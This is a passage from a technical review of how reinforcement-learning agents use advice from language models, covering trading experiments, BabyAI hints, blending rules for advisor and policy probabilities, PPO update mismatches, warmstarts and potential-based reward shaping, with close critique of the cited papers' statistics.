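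Darmanin reports a significant difference from the unadvised agent for every stock, with p below 0.05 in a paired t-test over 25 matched runs. The numbers in the table make this impossible for Microsoft. The averages differ by 0.02, and the standard deviation of the paired differences is at least 0.30 − 0.21 = 0.09, so the t statistic is at most 0.02 / (0.09/√25) ≈ 1.1, well below the required 2.06. The shorter article gives Microsoft 1.16 instead of 1.01, and much larger spreads for Amazon (0.58 instead of 0.09) and Apple (0.43 instead of 0.04). The gains on Amazon and Alphabet are large in both sets of figures, but the precision of the results is uncertain.

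Another problem is that GPT-4o mini's training data includes text written long after 2019, so the model may have learned what happened to these companies in the test years. Darmanin removed names from the news, but several of the professionals who reviewed the strategies could still identify the companies from the anonymised data. A language model might also identify them, which would make its advice better in this test than in live trading, where its training data can't include the outcome.

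Results from the low-risk version of the prompt give some evidence that the agents used the advice. Darmanin measured *maximum drawdown*, the portfolio's largest fall in value from a peak. It averaged 0.25 with low-risk advice and 0.36 without advice, and the article reports 0.31 with high-risk advice. The network design was the same, so the change in advice probably caused the difference. Drawdown still rose on some stocks, from 0.19 to 0.32 on Amazon and from 0.17 to 0.21 on Microsoft.

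### A short signal that the agent rejected

Darmanin examined one episode involving Apple stock. The language model recommended going short in December 2018 and long in January 2019, both times with a strength above 0.8. The short recommendation was right, since Apple's price fell in December, but the agent held a long position throughout the decline.

The agent's action values suggest why. By the end of training, it valued long positions at about 0.005 and short positions at close to 0. Darmanin gives two reasons for the low value of shorting. The trading environment limits losses on short positions by forcing the agent to buy back shares after a price rise, which shrinks the portfolio. The chosen stocks also mostly rose, so the agent had few chances to learn that shorting can be profitable. Advice to short, given as an input, has little effect on a network that has rarely profited from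 shorting.

The agent appears to have overridden the advice, but it may not have used it at all. A tester could check by feeding the trained network the same December prices with τ changed from −0.8 to +0.8. If the action values changed, the advice had affected them, but staying long had still scored highest. If they didn't change, the advice had no influence.

Microsoft is the stock on which the agent is most likely to have ignored the advice. Darmanin describes the language model's influence there as minor, and since the advice alone scored only 0.50, ignoring it would probably have been the right choice. On Meta, the advice alone scored 0.77 and the advised agent 0.46, and Darmanin suggests that the agent failed to make full use of the advice. Both interpretations are based on returns, which don't reliably show whether an agent uses an input. *LiveOption* (2026) removed inputs one at a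 time from language models that trade options. Without price sensitivities and data at several time scales, one model stopped trading in almost 96% of sessions, yet none of the removals had a statistically significant effect on returns. Similarly, the advice could have changed the agent's Microsoft trades considerably even though the Sharpe ratio barely changed.

Darmanin also writes that the agent often mistimed its entries and exits, but mistimed trades don't show that the advice itself was mistimed in the sense used here. The design does make timing errors more likely, though, because the signal stays the same for a month and τ doesn't show whether it is one day old or twenty.

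### When the relation between advice and reward changes

An agent's learned weights reflect the conditions of its training. Suppose that during training, prices rose 1% after good news 60% of the time and fell 1% otherwise. An agent that buys on good news earns 0.2% a day on average. If a crisis lowers the chance of a rise to 40%, the same rule loses 0.2% a day. The advisor may be reading the news as accurately as before, but the news no longer predicts the same price moves, and the agent's weights are fixed.

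The agent may also have learned little from its other inputs. While the advice accounts for most of the reward in training, the advantage averages close to zero, so training does little to increase the weights on prices. After the shift, such an agent can do worse than one that never received advice and had to learn from prices. The rule that advice can't have negative value still holds, because it applies only to an agent that is optimal for current conditions.

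*When Valid Signals Fail*, a 2026 paper by Yang, interprets a trading experiment in this way. A language model with fixed weights turned each day's news and company filings into five numerical features. A PPO agent received these features along with prices and technical indicators, and traded 21 large US stocks. Yang compared four sets of inputs, using five random seeds for each. The macroeconomic inputs were also five numbers, drawn from measures such as expected market volatility, government bond yields and credit spreads.

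| Inputs, second half of 2025 | Sharpe ratio (mean ± standard deviation) | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Prices and technical indicators | 0.809 ± 0.333 | 11.3% |
| The same plus language-model features | 1.001 ± 0.853 | 13.0% |
| The same plus macroeconomic features | 1.099 ± 0.695 | 16.0% |
| The same plus both | 1.038 ± 0.424 | 15.1% |

In the first half of 2025, which included a macroeconomic shock, the Sharpe ratio was 0.010 without the language-model features and −0.411 with them. Yang concludes that the features added noise during the shock and that the agent recovered in calmer conditions.

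The numbers are too uncertain to support that conclusion. No first-half configuration significantly beat the baseline. In the second half, the language-model features raised the average by 0.192, but with five seeds and spreads this large, the standard error of that difference is about 0.41. Yang's reported test compares the baseline with the agent that had both kinds of features and gives p = 0.49. If the first half was as variable as the second, the change from −0.421 to +0.192 is only about one standard error.

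A check on trading costs shows how much the results depend on the seed. For one seed in the first half, Yang reports a baseline Sharpe ratio of 1.156 at the standard cost, while the five-seed average was 0.010. If that seed was one of the five, the other four averaged about −0.28. Yang uses this check to argue that costs don't explain the baseline's advantage, but one seed so far from the average can't establish that.

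More seeds would not remove all the uncertainty, because every seed trades the same days. The standard error of an annualised Sharpe ratio from n trading days is roughly √(252/n), which is about 1.4 for a test of 120 days. Two agents tested on the same days share some of this error, so the difference between their Sharpe ratios is more precise, but half a year is still only one sample of market conditions. Yang acknowledges the low statistical power and recommends testing over several market regimes, including periods of stress, which is sound advice whatever caused the first-half result.

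### Were Yang's signals valid?

The paper's title presupposes that the features predicted returns and that the failure was in the policy. Yang chose the language model's prompt by its *information coefficient*, the rank correlation between predicted and actual returns across stocks. The coefficient is 1 if the features rank the stocks perfectly and 0 if they contain no information about their order. According to the abstract, the chosen prompt achieved a coefficient above 0.15 on data not used in the search.

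The supporting figure, 0.233, is an information ratio, which normally means the average daily correlation divided by its standard deviation. The average correlation was 0.040, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.17. With 38 stocks, the number Yang scored, features with no predictive power would produce a standard deviation of about 0.16. The average would have to persist for roughly 74 independent days to be two standard errors above zero, and longer if the forecasts cover overlapping periods. The selected prompt also failed its February check.

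A trader who can spread many small bets may profit from a correlation of 0.04, but a correlation that weak also means the agent might gain nothing from the features in either half of the year. Yang's result is therefore at least as consistent with poor advice as with good advice that stopped working after a shift.

Yang also writes that the agent gave 58% of its decision weight to the macroeconomic inputs. That figure comes from a separate tree model, which classifies cases by a series of yes-or-no questions about the inputs. A tree can rely heavily on an input that the PPO policy ignores, so the figure is not evidence of what the policy used.

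The macroeconomic features illustrate a limit of the information coefficient. Market volatility is the same number for every stock on a given day, so it can't rank one stock above another and its coefficient is zero. The agent could still use it to hold fewer stocks in a crisis, but a designer who selects features only by how well they rank stocks would discard it.

*Can Blindfolded LLMs Still Trade?* (2026) provides a counterexample from nearly the same months. Its trading system hides company identities from the language model and feeds the resulting features through a network that represents relations between stocks. From January to the start of August 2025, removing the language-model features lowered the average Sharpe ratio across 20 seeds from 1.40 to 1.14, so the shock didn't make all such advice useless. The comparison is imperfect because the reduced system also lost the encoder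 that turned text into numbers, and all 20 seeds cover the same 145 trading days.

### Frequent hints in a simple world

Giving the advice as an input is more likely to help in a grid world, where the rules stay fixed and the agent can try a task thousands of times. *Guiding Exploration in Reinforcement Learning Through LLM-Augmented Observations* (Jain and Grossmann, 2025) tested this on three tasks from BabyAI, a set of environments similar to DoorKey in which the agent receives its mission as a sentence. In GoToObj the agent walks to the only object in a room, in OpenDoor it goes to a particular door, and in PickupLoc it picks up an object identified by its location.

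Every five or ten steps, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 receives a text map of the grid, a PPO agent's last five actions and the mission. It returns the number of a suggested action, which becomes part of the agent's observation. A second input is 1 when a hint is present and 0 otherwise. Without this flag, the agent could mistake the neutral value used between hints for a suggestion. The agent must also learn to act without advice, because even with a hint every five steps, it has none for the other four.

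Jain and Grossmann inspected 30 hints by hand. Llama had read the state correctly in 76% of them, and 73% matched the best action. With so few hints, the true share that match the best action could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 86%. The figures are also averages over three tasks, so we can infer little from them about any one task.

These are the success rates after training, where the perfect hints come from a planner that knows the best action:

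| Task | No hints | Llama, every 5 steps | Llama, every 10 steps | Perfect, every 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoToObj | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| OpenDoor | 74.2% | 75.0% | 74.3% | 96.4% |
| PickupLoc | 17.2% | 29.5% | 18.9% | 42.1% |

The hints mainly sped up learning in GoToObj, where the agent reached 50% success after 120,000 frames (single steps in the environment) instead of 1.08 million. In OpenDoor, reaching 50% took 400,000 frames instead of 475,000. Jain and Grossmann report neither the number of seeds nor error bars, so the OpenDoor speed-up and the 0.8-point gain in final success could be due to chance, though the ninefold speed-up in GoToObj is less likely to be.

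In OpenDoor, perfect hints raised success by 22 points, so the agent was able to learn to use the hint input. Llama's hints, given through the same input at the same frequency, barely changed success, which suggests that their quality was the problem. Frequency also mattered in PickupLoc, where giving hints every ten steps instead of every five removed most of the gain.

The gain in PickupLoc also depends on whether the agents receive the mission sentence. In the main comparison, Llama receives it but the PPO agent doesn't, so the hint is the agent's only source of information about which object to pick up. An added feature should help most in that situation. When the agents with and without hints both received the sentence, success was 20.4% with hints and 15.9% without, and the gain shrank from 12.3 points to 4.5. Oddly, the sentence lowered both scores, perhaps because the agents hadn't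 learned to read it within the 5 million frames allowed for the harder tasks.

Jain and Grossmann also tried hints that name a subgoal, such as "go next to an object", instead of an action. In GoToObj, even perfect subgoals gave no improvement. The likely reason is that the subgoal in that task presumably stays the same throughout, so it can't help the agent choose between turning left and moving forward.

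The paper argues that agents in this design learn to follow helpful hints and ignore wrong ones. The success rates are consistent with this but don't prove it, because an agent that followed every hint could also improve when about three quarters of the hints are right. A test of the claim would need to count how often the trained agent follows right hints, and how often it follows wrong ones, in states where its own choice differs from the hint.

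With the hints, reaching 50% success in GoToObj took 960,000 fewer frames but about 24,000 calls to Llama. This is worthwhile if each frame comes from a slow physical robot, but not if it comes from a fast simulator. The calls may also continue after training, because the finished policy still takes the hint as an input. The designer must either keep the advisor running or set the flag to 0 permanently, although the flag was only ever 0 for a few steps at a time during training.

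## Blending advice with the policy's action probabilities

A policy that receives advice as an input may need thousands of episodes to learn how useful the advice is. Blending avoids this delay because the advice influences the agent's actions from the first step. Wrong advice also has an immediate influence, and how long it lasts depends on the rule for combining the advisor's action probabilities with the policy's.

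### Multiplying and averaging

The approach, called *policy shaping*, goes back to 2013 and to human teachers. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping*, let a teacher label the agent's last action "right" or "wrong". Earlier systems had turned such labels into extra reward, whereas this one uses them as evidence about which action is best. Each label is correct with probability C, the teacher's *consistency*. If an action has Δ more "right" labels than "wrong" ones, the probability that it is optimal, judged from its own labels, is

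C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

With C = 0.8, one "right" label gives 0.80 and three give 0.98. When only one action can be best, labels on the other actions count as well, and the teacher's policy gives action a a probability proportional to C^Δₐ × (1 − C)^(sum of Δ over the other actions). The system multiplies this by the agent's own estimate and rescales the products to add up to 1:

P(a) ∝ P_advisor(a) × P_policy(a)

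Multiplication is the best possible rule if the two sources err independently, but this is less likely to hold for a language model. Griffith and colleagues assume that the teacher knows the right answer and makes random slips, which cancel out over many labels. A language model may repeat the same mistake, and five mistaken "right" labels at C = 0.8 would make the system 99.9% sure of a wrong action. The policy's probabilities also mean something different with PPO. Griffith and colleagues' agent estimates the probability that each action is optimal, while a PPO policy's probabilities only describe how often it takes each action.

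The alternative is a weighted average, or linear mixture:

P(a) = w × P_advisor(a) + (1 − w) × P_policy(a)

In the simplest version, a schedule lowers the blending weight w from 1 to 0 over training. Shoaeinaeini and Harrison set it from the advisor's normalised entropy H instead, and Bhatta and colleagues adopted their rule:

P(a) = (1 − H) × P_advisor(a) + H × P_policy(a)

The entropy has to be normalised by dividing it by ln k, where k is the number of actions. Otherwise, an advisor that gives five actions equal probability would have an entropy of 1.61 and receive a weight of −0.61.

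Fixed schedules had already performed poorly with simulated teachers. Griffith and colleagues compared their product with a switch that hands control to the teacher's preferred action with a probability that rises after each label and decays otherwise. They used small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger and averaged 500 runs per condition, scoring each method on a scale where 0 is the unaided agent's performance and 1 is the maximum possible. When the teacher labelled every action correctly, the product scored 0.77 in Pac-Man and 0.45 in Frogger, and the switch scored 0.34 and 0.07. When the teacher labelled half the actions and 80% of the labels were right, the product scored 0.13 and 0.22, and the switch scored −0.18 and 0.01. When they kept the same settings for a Frogger grid with 33,360 states, the switch had almost no effect because its decay schedule suited a smaller game.

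### A confident advisor against a competent policy

The entropy rule has no timetable, but it has a different blind spot. Suppose the agent has five actions. The advisor puts 0.95 on a wrong one and 0.0125 on each of the others, so H is about 0.17. The policy has learned this state well: it puts 0.90 on the right action and 0.025 on each of the rest. The mixture takes the wrong action with probability

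0.83 × 0.95 + 0.17 × 0.025 ≈ 0.80

and the right one with probability 0.16. The policy's own certainty appears nowhere in the weight, so more training barely helps. The following table gives the chance of the wrong action as the policy improves, with the product rule for comparison.

| Policy's probability for the right action | Wrong action, entropy-weighted mixture | Wrong action, product |
|---|---|---|
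| 0.20 (untrained) | 83% | 95% |
| 0.90 | 80% | 66% |
| 0.99 | 79% | 16% |
| 0.999 | 79% | 2% |

The product does worse than the mixture at the start, because an untrained policy has no learned preferences to counter the advice. But once the policy becomes certain, it can override the advice. With the mixture, the agent chooses the wrong action 79% of the time in this state even if the policy is perfect.

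The damage this does depends on the state. If the wrong action is walking into a wall, the agent stays where it is and tries again, and it takes the right action about once in six attempts. If the advisor instead puts 0.999 on the wall, H drops to 0.006 and the right action's probability drops to 0.5%, so the agent has about a 24% chance of taking it at least once in 50 attempts. Two advisors that are wrong in the same states can therefore produce very different success rates because one is slightly less certain.

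### Returns in the two grid-world systems

Shoaeinaeini and Harrison trained each of their agents for 3,040 episodes on a 4 × 4 grid and reported the area under the reward curve, which increases when an agent learns faster or reaches a higher final reward.

| Agent, 2024 | Area under the reward curve |
|---|---|
| Entropy-weighted mixture, with dropout | 4318.65 |
| Entropy-weighted mixture, without dropout | 4240.22 |
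| Weight decaying linearly from 1 to 0, with dropout | 2977.79 |
| No advisor | 938.24 |

Adding the repeated dropout passes meant to calibrate BERT raised the area by 1.8%, while replacing the linear decay with the entropy rule raised it by 45%. The blending rule therefore mattered far more than the calibration. With one seed per agent, the 1.8% gain could easily be due to chance.

The larger difference may have arisen because BERT kept control for longer under the entropy rule, even though the underlying policy was no better. As the schedule reduced BERT's weight to 0, the agent's reward trended downwards. By the last episodes, that agent was acting on its policy alone, and the policy evidently had not learned to do without help. The reward rose under the entropy rule, which never withdraws an advisor that stays confident.

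Running the trained policy with the blending weight set to 0 would settle this, but neither Shoaeinaeini and Harrison nor Bhatta and colleagues report that test. The 2026 paper reports the following figures, each from 1,000 training episodes of at most 50 steps.

| Agent, 2026 | Success, 4 × 4 | Mean steps to goal, 4 × 4 | Success, 8 × 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy-weighted mixture, with dropout | 99.9% | 7.24 | 99.7% |
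| Entropy-weighted mixture, without dropout | 94.0% | 18.39 | 72.3% |
| Decaying weight | 74.9% | 15.84 | 0.1% |
| No advisor | 5.9% | 35.54 | 0.0% |

The 99.9% success rate covers the whole training run, in which the agent failed once in 1,000 episodes. Bhatta and colleagues first updated the policy after episode 50, so the agent must have reached the goal in at least 49 of its first 50 episodes with an untrained policy. By the same reasoning, it succeeded in at least 47 of the first 50 in the 8 × 8 grid. BERT was solving the task from the beginning, and these success rates don't show whether PPO learned anything.

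The decaying-weight row is hard to interpret because Bhatta and colleagues describe it in two ways. In their main description, the language model fully controls this agent at the start. But the agent reached the goal only once in 1,000 episodes on the 8 × 8 grid, while the entropy-weighted agent, which started almost identically, succeeded almost every time. The decaying-weight agent's average reward was −0.29, close to the −0.36 of the agent with no advisor. Elsewhere the researchers call the same row "PPO alone", which fits the 8 × 8 result better.

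Dropout made a much larger difference here than in 2024. The wall example suggests that this could be because averaging several passes makes an extreme probability less extreme, which lets the agent escape from a bad recommendation before the 50 steps run out. But the paper's settings table gives a reason for caution. At a dropout rate of 5%, the agent needed 7 steps with eight passes and 50, the episode limit, with four. Halving the number of passes shouldn't turn near-perfect behaviour into failure, so some runs evidently fail for reasons that the paper doesn't identify. Since every run used the same seed (42), those reasons could also explain the gap between 94.0% and 99.9%.

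Both advisors also learned from examples of correct actions. Shoaeinaeini and Harrison trained BERT on an oracle's actions, and Bhatta and colleagues trained it on those of A*, a standard route-planning algorithm. Anyone who has such a planner could let it control the agent directly. Bhatta and colleagues report an 86% reduction in environment steps, from 49,147 to 7,286, but this excludes the 21,500 labelled states used to train the advisor. The grid's width and height also determine the positions of the key, door and goal, so there is little variation that could lead the advisor to make mistakes. The results show that an agent can do well by imitating a planner through BERT, but they provide little evidence about a general language model whose advice comes from text.

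### Which probability PPO needs

Blending has a second cost, which falls on the learning algorithm. After collecting experience, PPO compares each action's current probability with its probability at the time the agent took it:

r = π_new(a|s) / π_old(a|s)

It then maximises the average of min(r × A, clip(r, 0.8, 1.2) × A), where A is the advantage. Schulman and colleagues assume that π_old generated the data. *Missing Old Logits in Asynchronous Agentic RL* (2026) explains that clipping stops a sample from influencing the policy if A is positive and r is above 1.2, or if A is negative and r is below 0.8.

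In a blended system, the actions in the training data are sampled from the mixture. If the roles in the earlier example are reversed, the advisor gives the right action a probability of 0.95, while the policy gives it 0.025 and gives a wrong action 0.90. The agent then takes the right action 80% of the time. The designer can account for sampling from the mixture in three ways, which differ greatly in how strongly each visit to the state pushes the policy towards the right action.

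| What the system puts in the ratio at the start of an update | r for the right action | Average push per visit |
|---|---|---|
| Policy's probability above and below (0.025 / 0.025) | 1 | 0.80 |
| Policy's probability above, mixture's below (0.025 / 0.80) | 0.03 | 0.025 |
| Mixture's probability above and below (0.80 / 0.80) | 1 | 0.004 |

The second row is the standard correction for data from another source. It gives the policy the same average update as it would get without an advisor, so advice helps only by taking the agent to states it would not have reached. It also makes learning less stable. The wrong action, which the policy favours and the mixture rarely takes, gets r = 0.90/0.16 ≈ 5.6, and PPO's clipping doesn't limit a large r when the advantage is negative. In the third row, the system treats the mixture as the policy it is training. This is mathematically sound, but the advisor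 already makes the mixture usually avoid the wrong action in this state, so the policy gets only a fraction H of the usual update.

The first row treats blended actions as the policy's own. This moves the policy towards good advice 32 times faster than it would move alone, but it introduces an error when the agent's expectations are off. If every action turns out better than expected by the same amount, the effects of a policy-gradient update on the different actions cancel on average, but only if the policy chose the actions. With blended data, a general underestimate raises the probability of whatever the agent did most, which is whatever the advisor recommended. In the original example, where the advice was wrong, an underestimate of size b by itself raises the wrong action's score by about 0.77b per unit of step size.

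Bad advice can also do harm by causing an action to be punished too often. An agent that acts on its own policy soon stops taking an action that fails, but a confident advisor keeps choosing it, so the updates keep lowering its probability. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026) proves that penalising illegal moves in states the agent visits also suppresses those moves in unvisited states where they are legal, because the network shares features between states. If the same happens with advice, an advisor that recommends "toggle" in front of walls could make the policy less likely to toggle a door.

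The closest controlled measurement of the mismatch, though without a language model, is in Huang and Ontañón (2020), *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*. They trained PPO agents to harvest resources in a simple strategy game, using a mask to rule out invalid choices of unit. One version used the masked probabilities both to choose actions and to update the policy, while a naive version chose with the mask but updated without it. On the largest map, the naive agent needed 49% of the training time to reach the target return, against 18% for the consistent one, and its policy changed far more between updates. Its final return was nearly as good, at 38.5 against 40, and on the smallest map its final return was the best of all. These results are averages over four seeds. The experiment may also understate the problems a fallible advisor can cause, because a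 mask built from the rules of the game is never wrong.

It isn't clear which row of the table describes the grid-world systems. In Bhatta and colleagues' published algorithm, the agent stores the state, action, reward and next state, but no probability. The system could later recompute the policy's probability from saved weights, but it could not recover the mixture's probability because eight new dropout passes would give a slightly different result. To use either of the consistent versions, a designer has to save the advisor's full distribution and the blending weight at every step.

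Some evidence from outside the grid worlds suggests that the update deserves as much attention as the sampling. *Selective Expert Guidance for Effective and Diverse Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) mixes an expert into the training of a 7-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, with a weight that decays from 1 to 0. The model scored 76.8% on a standard test set after ordinary training with GRPO, a relative of PPO. Mixing the expert into the sampled answers raised the score to 79.4%, and adding a mixed-policy training objective raised it to 81.4%.

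### When the advisor leaves

The mismatch disappears if the policy chooses every action itself and the advice enters the training loss instead. *A Comparative Evaluation of Teacher-Guided Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Autonomous Cyber Operations* (2025) tests this on agents that defend a simulated computer network. At first the policy learns only to match the teacher's recommendation. The weight on that goal then either shrinks by 25% at each training interval or drops to zero after three intervals. Both versions reached the teacher's level by about episode 20, while an agent without a teacher took five times as long.

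An agent can match its advisor more easily than it can keep up that performance after the advisor is removed. *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models into Lightweight Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) reports that a PPO agent's performance in the same field declined from the teacher's level as the agent moved to independent learning. PPO uses a second network, the *critic*, to predict returns. Freezing the critic after the handover caused a marked drop between episodes 350 and 500, probably because the critic had been trained only on states the teacher led the agent to and could not predict returns from others. Smaller learning rates slowed the decline, but partly because they kept the policy from moving away from the teacher at all.

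The form of a language model's advice seems to affect how well an agent performs after the advice stops. In *Large Language Model Integration with Reinforcement Learning to Augment Decision-Making* (2025), guidance stopped at episode 64. Agents that had received the advice as a probability distribution then averaged a reward of about 68, against about 59 for agents that had received only the model's top choice. The agent without guidance caught up at around episode 4,800, so guidance sped up learning but did not produce a better final policy.

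A policy can come to depend on help even when that help is perfectly reliable. When Huang and Ontañón removed the mask from agents that had trained with it, the average return fell from 40 to 33.5 on the smallest map and to 17.4 on the largest, where the agents tried to command a nonexistent unit about 150 times per episode. Those agents had used the consistent update, so that update doesn't prevent dependence. Designers can detect dependence only by evaluating the policy without the advisor, which they can do at intervals during training by setting the blending weight to 0 for a few episodes and excluding those episodes from the updates.

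### Learning from an advice policy that is wrong in places

An agent that learns action values, such as DQN, does not need the missing probability, because its learning target is the same whoever chose the current action. This makes DQN a natural choice for learning from imperfect advice. *Reinforcement Learning from LLM-Generated (Suboptimal) Demonstrations* (Kadkol and Wong, 2026) studied it in four small grid tasks, three of which involve a key and a locked door.

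Their advisor is a program. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a current Anthropic model, reads a description of the task and writes rules such as "if a key is directly ahead, pick it up". This takes a handful of queries in total, whereas the BERT systems consult their advisor at every step. It also takes a little human effort, because the researchers watched each program run and sent back corrections, about six times for the hardest task. During training, the share of steps on which the agent follows the program falls from 25% to 2.5%. The agent takes random actions equally often, and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimated value. By the end, a wrong rule can therefore determine the action on one step in 40, compared with four in five in the worked failure above.

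The program also gives the agent a head start, for which Kadkol and Wong compare two methods. The direct one, *action warmstart*, stores the program's successful episodes and trains the DQN on them before it acts. The DQN then sees values only for actions that the program took, so it starts out copying them, mistakes included. *Value warmstart* is meant to keep the information about good places to be and throw away the choice of actions:

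1. Run the program for 200 episodes and keep the failures too.
2. Train a network to imitate it from the agent's limited view, because the program sees the whole grid.
3. Run the imitator for another 200 episodes and record the return that followed each observation.
4. Fit a value V(o) to those returns.
5. Start the DQN with Q(o, a) = V(o) for every action a.

The agent begins with an idea of which situations lead to success and no preference between actions.

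They controlled the quality of the advice by taking a program that solved an eight-stage task (find a key, unlock a door, put the key down, fetch a box from the next room) and replacing one or two stages with random actions. A DQN without advice received almost no reward on this task. The next table compares five seeds of value warmstart with the damaged program itself, on a scale where 1 is the highest return.

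| Stage replaced with random actions | Return of the program alone | Agent with value warmstart |
|---|---|---|
| Picking up the key, or toggling the door | about 0.88 | about 0.9 within 0.5 million steps |
| Walking to the door | about 0.56 | similar, after a short delay |
| Walking to the box | about 0.2 | comparable only near the end of training |
| Walking to the door and to the box | not given | levels off at about 0.6 |

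The agent ended well above its advisor in the two single-stage cases where the advice was seriously damaged. By contrast, action warmstart on the same programs started high and fell to near zero between 0.5 and 1 million steps. When one stage was random, it had recovered only to between 0.4 and 0.7 by 2 million steps. Kadkol and Wong attribute the collapse to online updates that overwrote the copied behaviour before the agent had learned to get past the damaged stage. The fading advice can't be the whole cause, because the agents with value warmstart followed the same schedule and didn't collapse.

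The comparison doesn't prove that ignoring the program's actions caused the difference. Value warmstart also learns from failed episodes and uses complete returns. The other method passes reward back a few steps at a time, which is slow when only the last step is rewarded. The experiments also don't separate the effect of the head start from that of the continuing advice during exploration.

The damage was also mild. An agent moving at random next to a key eventually picks it up, which is why two of the damaged programs still scored 0.88. The faulty programs that Claude wrote for the agent's limited view instead went in circles or alternated between two actions, and an agent can repeat such a loop until the episode ends. Kadkol and Wong imitated that range of quality with hand-written programs but tested them only with action warmstart, so value warmstart has not yet been tested with a program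 that loops. In their tests on the key, door and box task, the worst program left the agent at a return of about 0.1, while agents that started from the two better ones were still improving when training ended.

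## Designing the reward so that advice helps and can be outgrown

Kadkol and Wong's head start affects the agent's starting point. Putting advice in the reward can also affect the policy the agent ends up learning, because it optimises the total reward, including the part that comes from advice.

### Paying for obedience, and advice that doesn't pay

A reward can keep advice from helping in two ways, which need different fixes. If the designer adds a bonus for following advice, the agent may get more reward by collecting the bonus than by doing the task. Or the task reward itself may give the agent no incentive to follow good advice.

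Suppose an advisor correctly forecasts that a stock will rise. The expected gain is 0.08%, but buying and selling the stock costs 0.10%. Acting on the forecast therefore loses 0.02% on average, so the agent is right to ignore it. A designer who notices only that the agent ignores the advice might add a bonus of 0.05% for each trade that follows it. The agent would then earn an average reward of 0.03% per trade in training but still lose 0.02% per trade in the market, or about 5% over 250 trades.

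The designer should first check whether 0.10% is the real cost. If it is, advice with a longer horizon may help. A stock that rises by 0.08% a day for five days gains 0.40%, and the agent pays the cost only once.

Costs of this kind mattered in a live contest in which six language models traded cryptocurrency, as Protos reported in *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can't trade crypto*. Nof1, which ran the contest, found that fees erased the small, quick gains the models took in early runs. But fees don't explain all the losses. Gemini paid $1,331 in fees on 238 trades, less than a quarter of its $5,671 loss.

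### A loop worth 5.26

Obedience bonuses go wrong most clearly when the agent can collect them repeatedly. Suppose an agent can move back and forth between two places, A and B, and the advisor considers B closer to the goal. The designer pays a bonus of 1 for each arrival in B. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that starts in A and shuttles forever collects

1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 5.26

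If the agent can earn more by looping to collect the bonus repeatedly than by reaching the goal, its best policy is never to go to the goal. A smaller bonus may not help when the agent discounts less. At γ = 0.99 the loop is worth about 50 times the bonus, so even a bonus of 0.02 per arrival adds up to 1.0, while DoorKey's goal is worth only 0.61 from 40 steps away.

In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) recounts the case of a simulated cyclist that earned extra reward for riding towards its destination but wasn't penalised for riding away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) give the example of a robot footballer that earns a reward for getting the ball, and can collect more by touching it repeatedly than by scoring.

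Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus without this flaw. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, which is higher for more promising states. When the agent moves from s to s′, the system adds

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward. This is *potential-based shaping*. The agent gains when it moves to a better state and pays when it moves back. If A has potential 0 and B has potential 1, the step from A to B earns 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9, and the step back earns 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1. The return step comes one step later, so it counts for −0.9. Each round trip sums to zero, and so does the endless loop.

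The same cancellation works on any path. Over T steps, the discounted shaping terms add up to γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), because every potential in between appears once with each sign. On an endless path, the first term goes to zero if the potentials are bounded. This leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state and so can't make one policy better than another.

Klassen's slides set out the proof in terms of action values. Under the best policy, the value of action a in state s satisfies

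Q*(s, a) = E[R + γ maxₐ′ Q*(s′, a′)]

where R is the task reward. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add and subtract γΦ(s′) inside the brackets:

Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ maxₐ′ (Q*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))]

The first three terms in the brackets are the shaped reward, so the equation has the same form as the first one, with Q* − Φ in place of Q*. Q* − Φ therefore gives the best action values in the shaped task. Shaping lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, so the best action stays the same. The same subtraction works for any fixed policy, so a nearly optimal policy in the shaped task is also nearly optimal in the original one.

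### What the guarantee requires

The theorem has conditions that a language model's scores can easily break.

- The potential must depend on the state alone. A prompt that asks "was that a good move?" doesn't produce a potential, but "how promising is this situation?" can.
- The shaping term must use the agent's own discount factor. If the designer leaves γ out of F in the example above, the two steps earn 1 and −1, and the endless loop is worth 0.53 again.
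- The potential must be 0 when the episode ends. Otherwise the agent keeps part of the potential of its last state, and may prefer to finish somewhere promising without completing the task. With γ = 1, the theorem also requires every policy to reach an end state eventually.
- The score that the agent receives on entering a state must be the score it gives back on leaving. A language model may score the same state differently on two calls, so the system should store the first answer and reuse it.

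Ng and colleagues also proved that any bonus on transitions that isn't potential-based changes the best policy in some environment, so only the potential-based form is safe when the designer knows nothing about the environment. In a particular task, other changes to the reward, such as doubling every reward, may be harmless. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) catalogues such cases.

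Under the theorem, the best policy stays the same, but the agent may not find it quickly. Suppose the advisor mistakenly gives a dead end a potential of 10 and its neighbours 0. At γ = 0.9, entering the dead end adds 9 to the reward, and leaving it one step later subtracts 10. The two cancel after discounting, but an agent that has not yet learned about the later penalty will keep going in.

Wiewiora explains why in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*. An agent with this shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped agent whose initial action values are Φ(s). A bad potential therefore has the same effect as bad initial values, which the agent has to correct through experience. For a simple learner with a table of values, this shaping is also equivalent to Kadkol and Wong's value warmstart.

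The ideal potential is the value of each state under the best policy, because the shaped task then has a value of zero everywhere and the agent has little left to learn. A designer doesn't know these values, but a rough estimate may be enough. In one of Ng and colleagues' test tasks, the agent had to collect four flags in order on a grid and then reach a goal, with a reward of −1 per step. Their potential was −t × (5 − n − 0.5)/5, where n is the number of subgoals completed and t is the estimated number of steps from the state to the goal by the direct route. When t is 40, each flag raises the potential by 8. A language model could supply the ordered list of subgoals for this formula, which is a smaller task than scoring every move.

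### When the advice names an action

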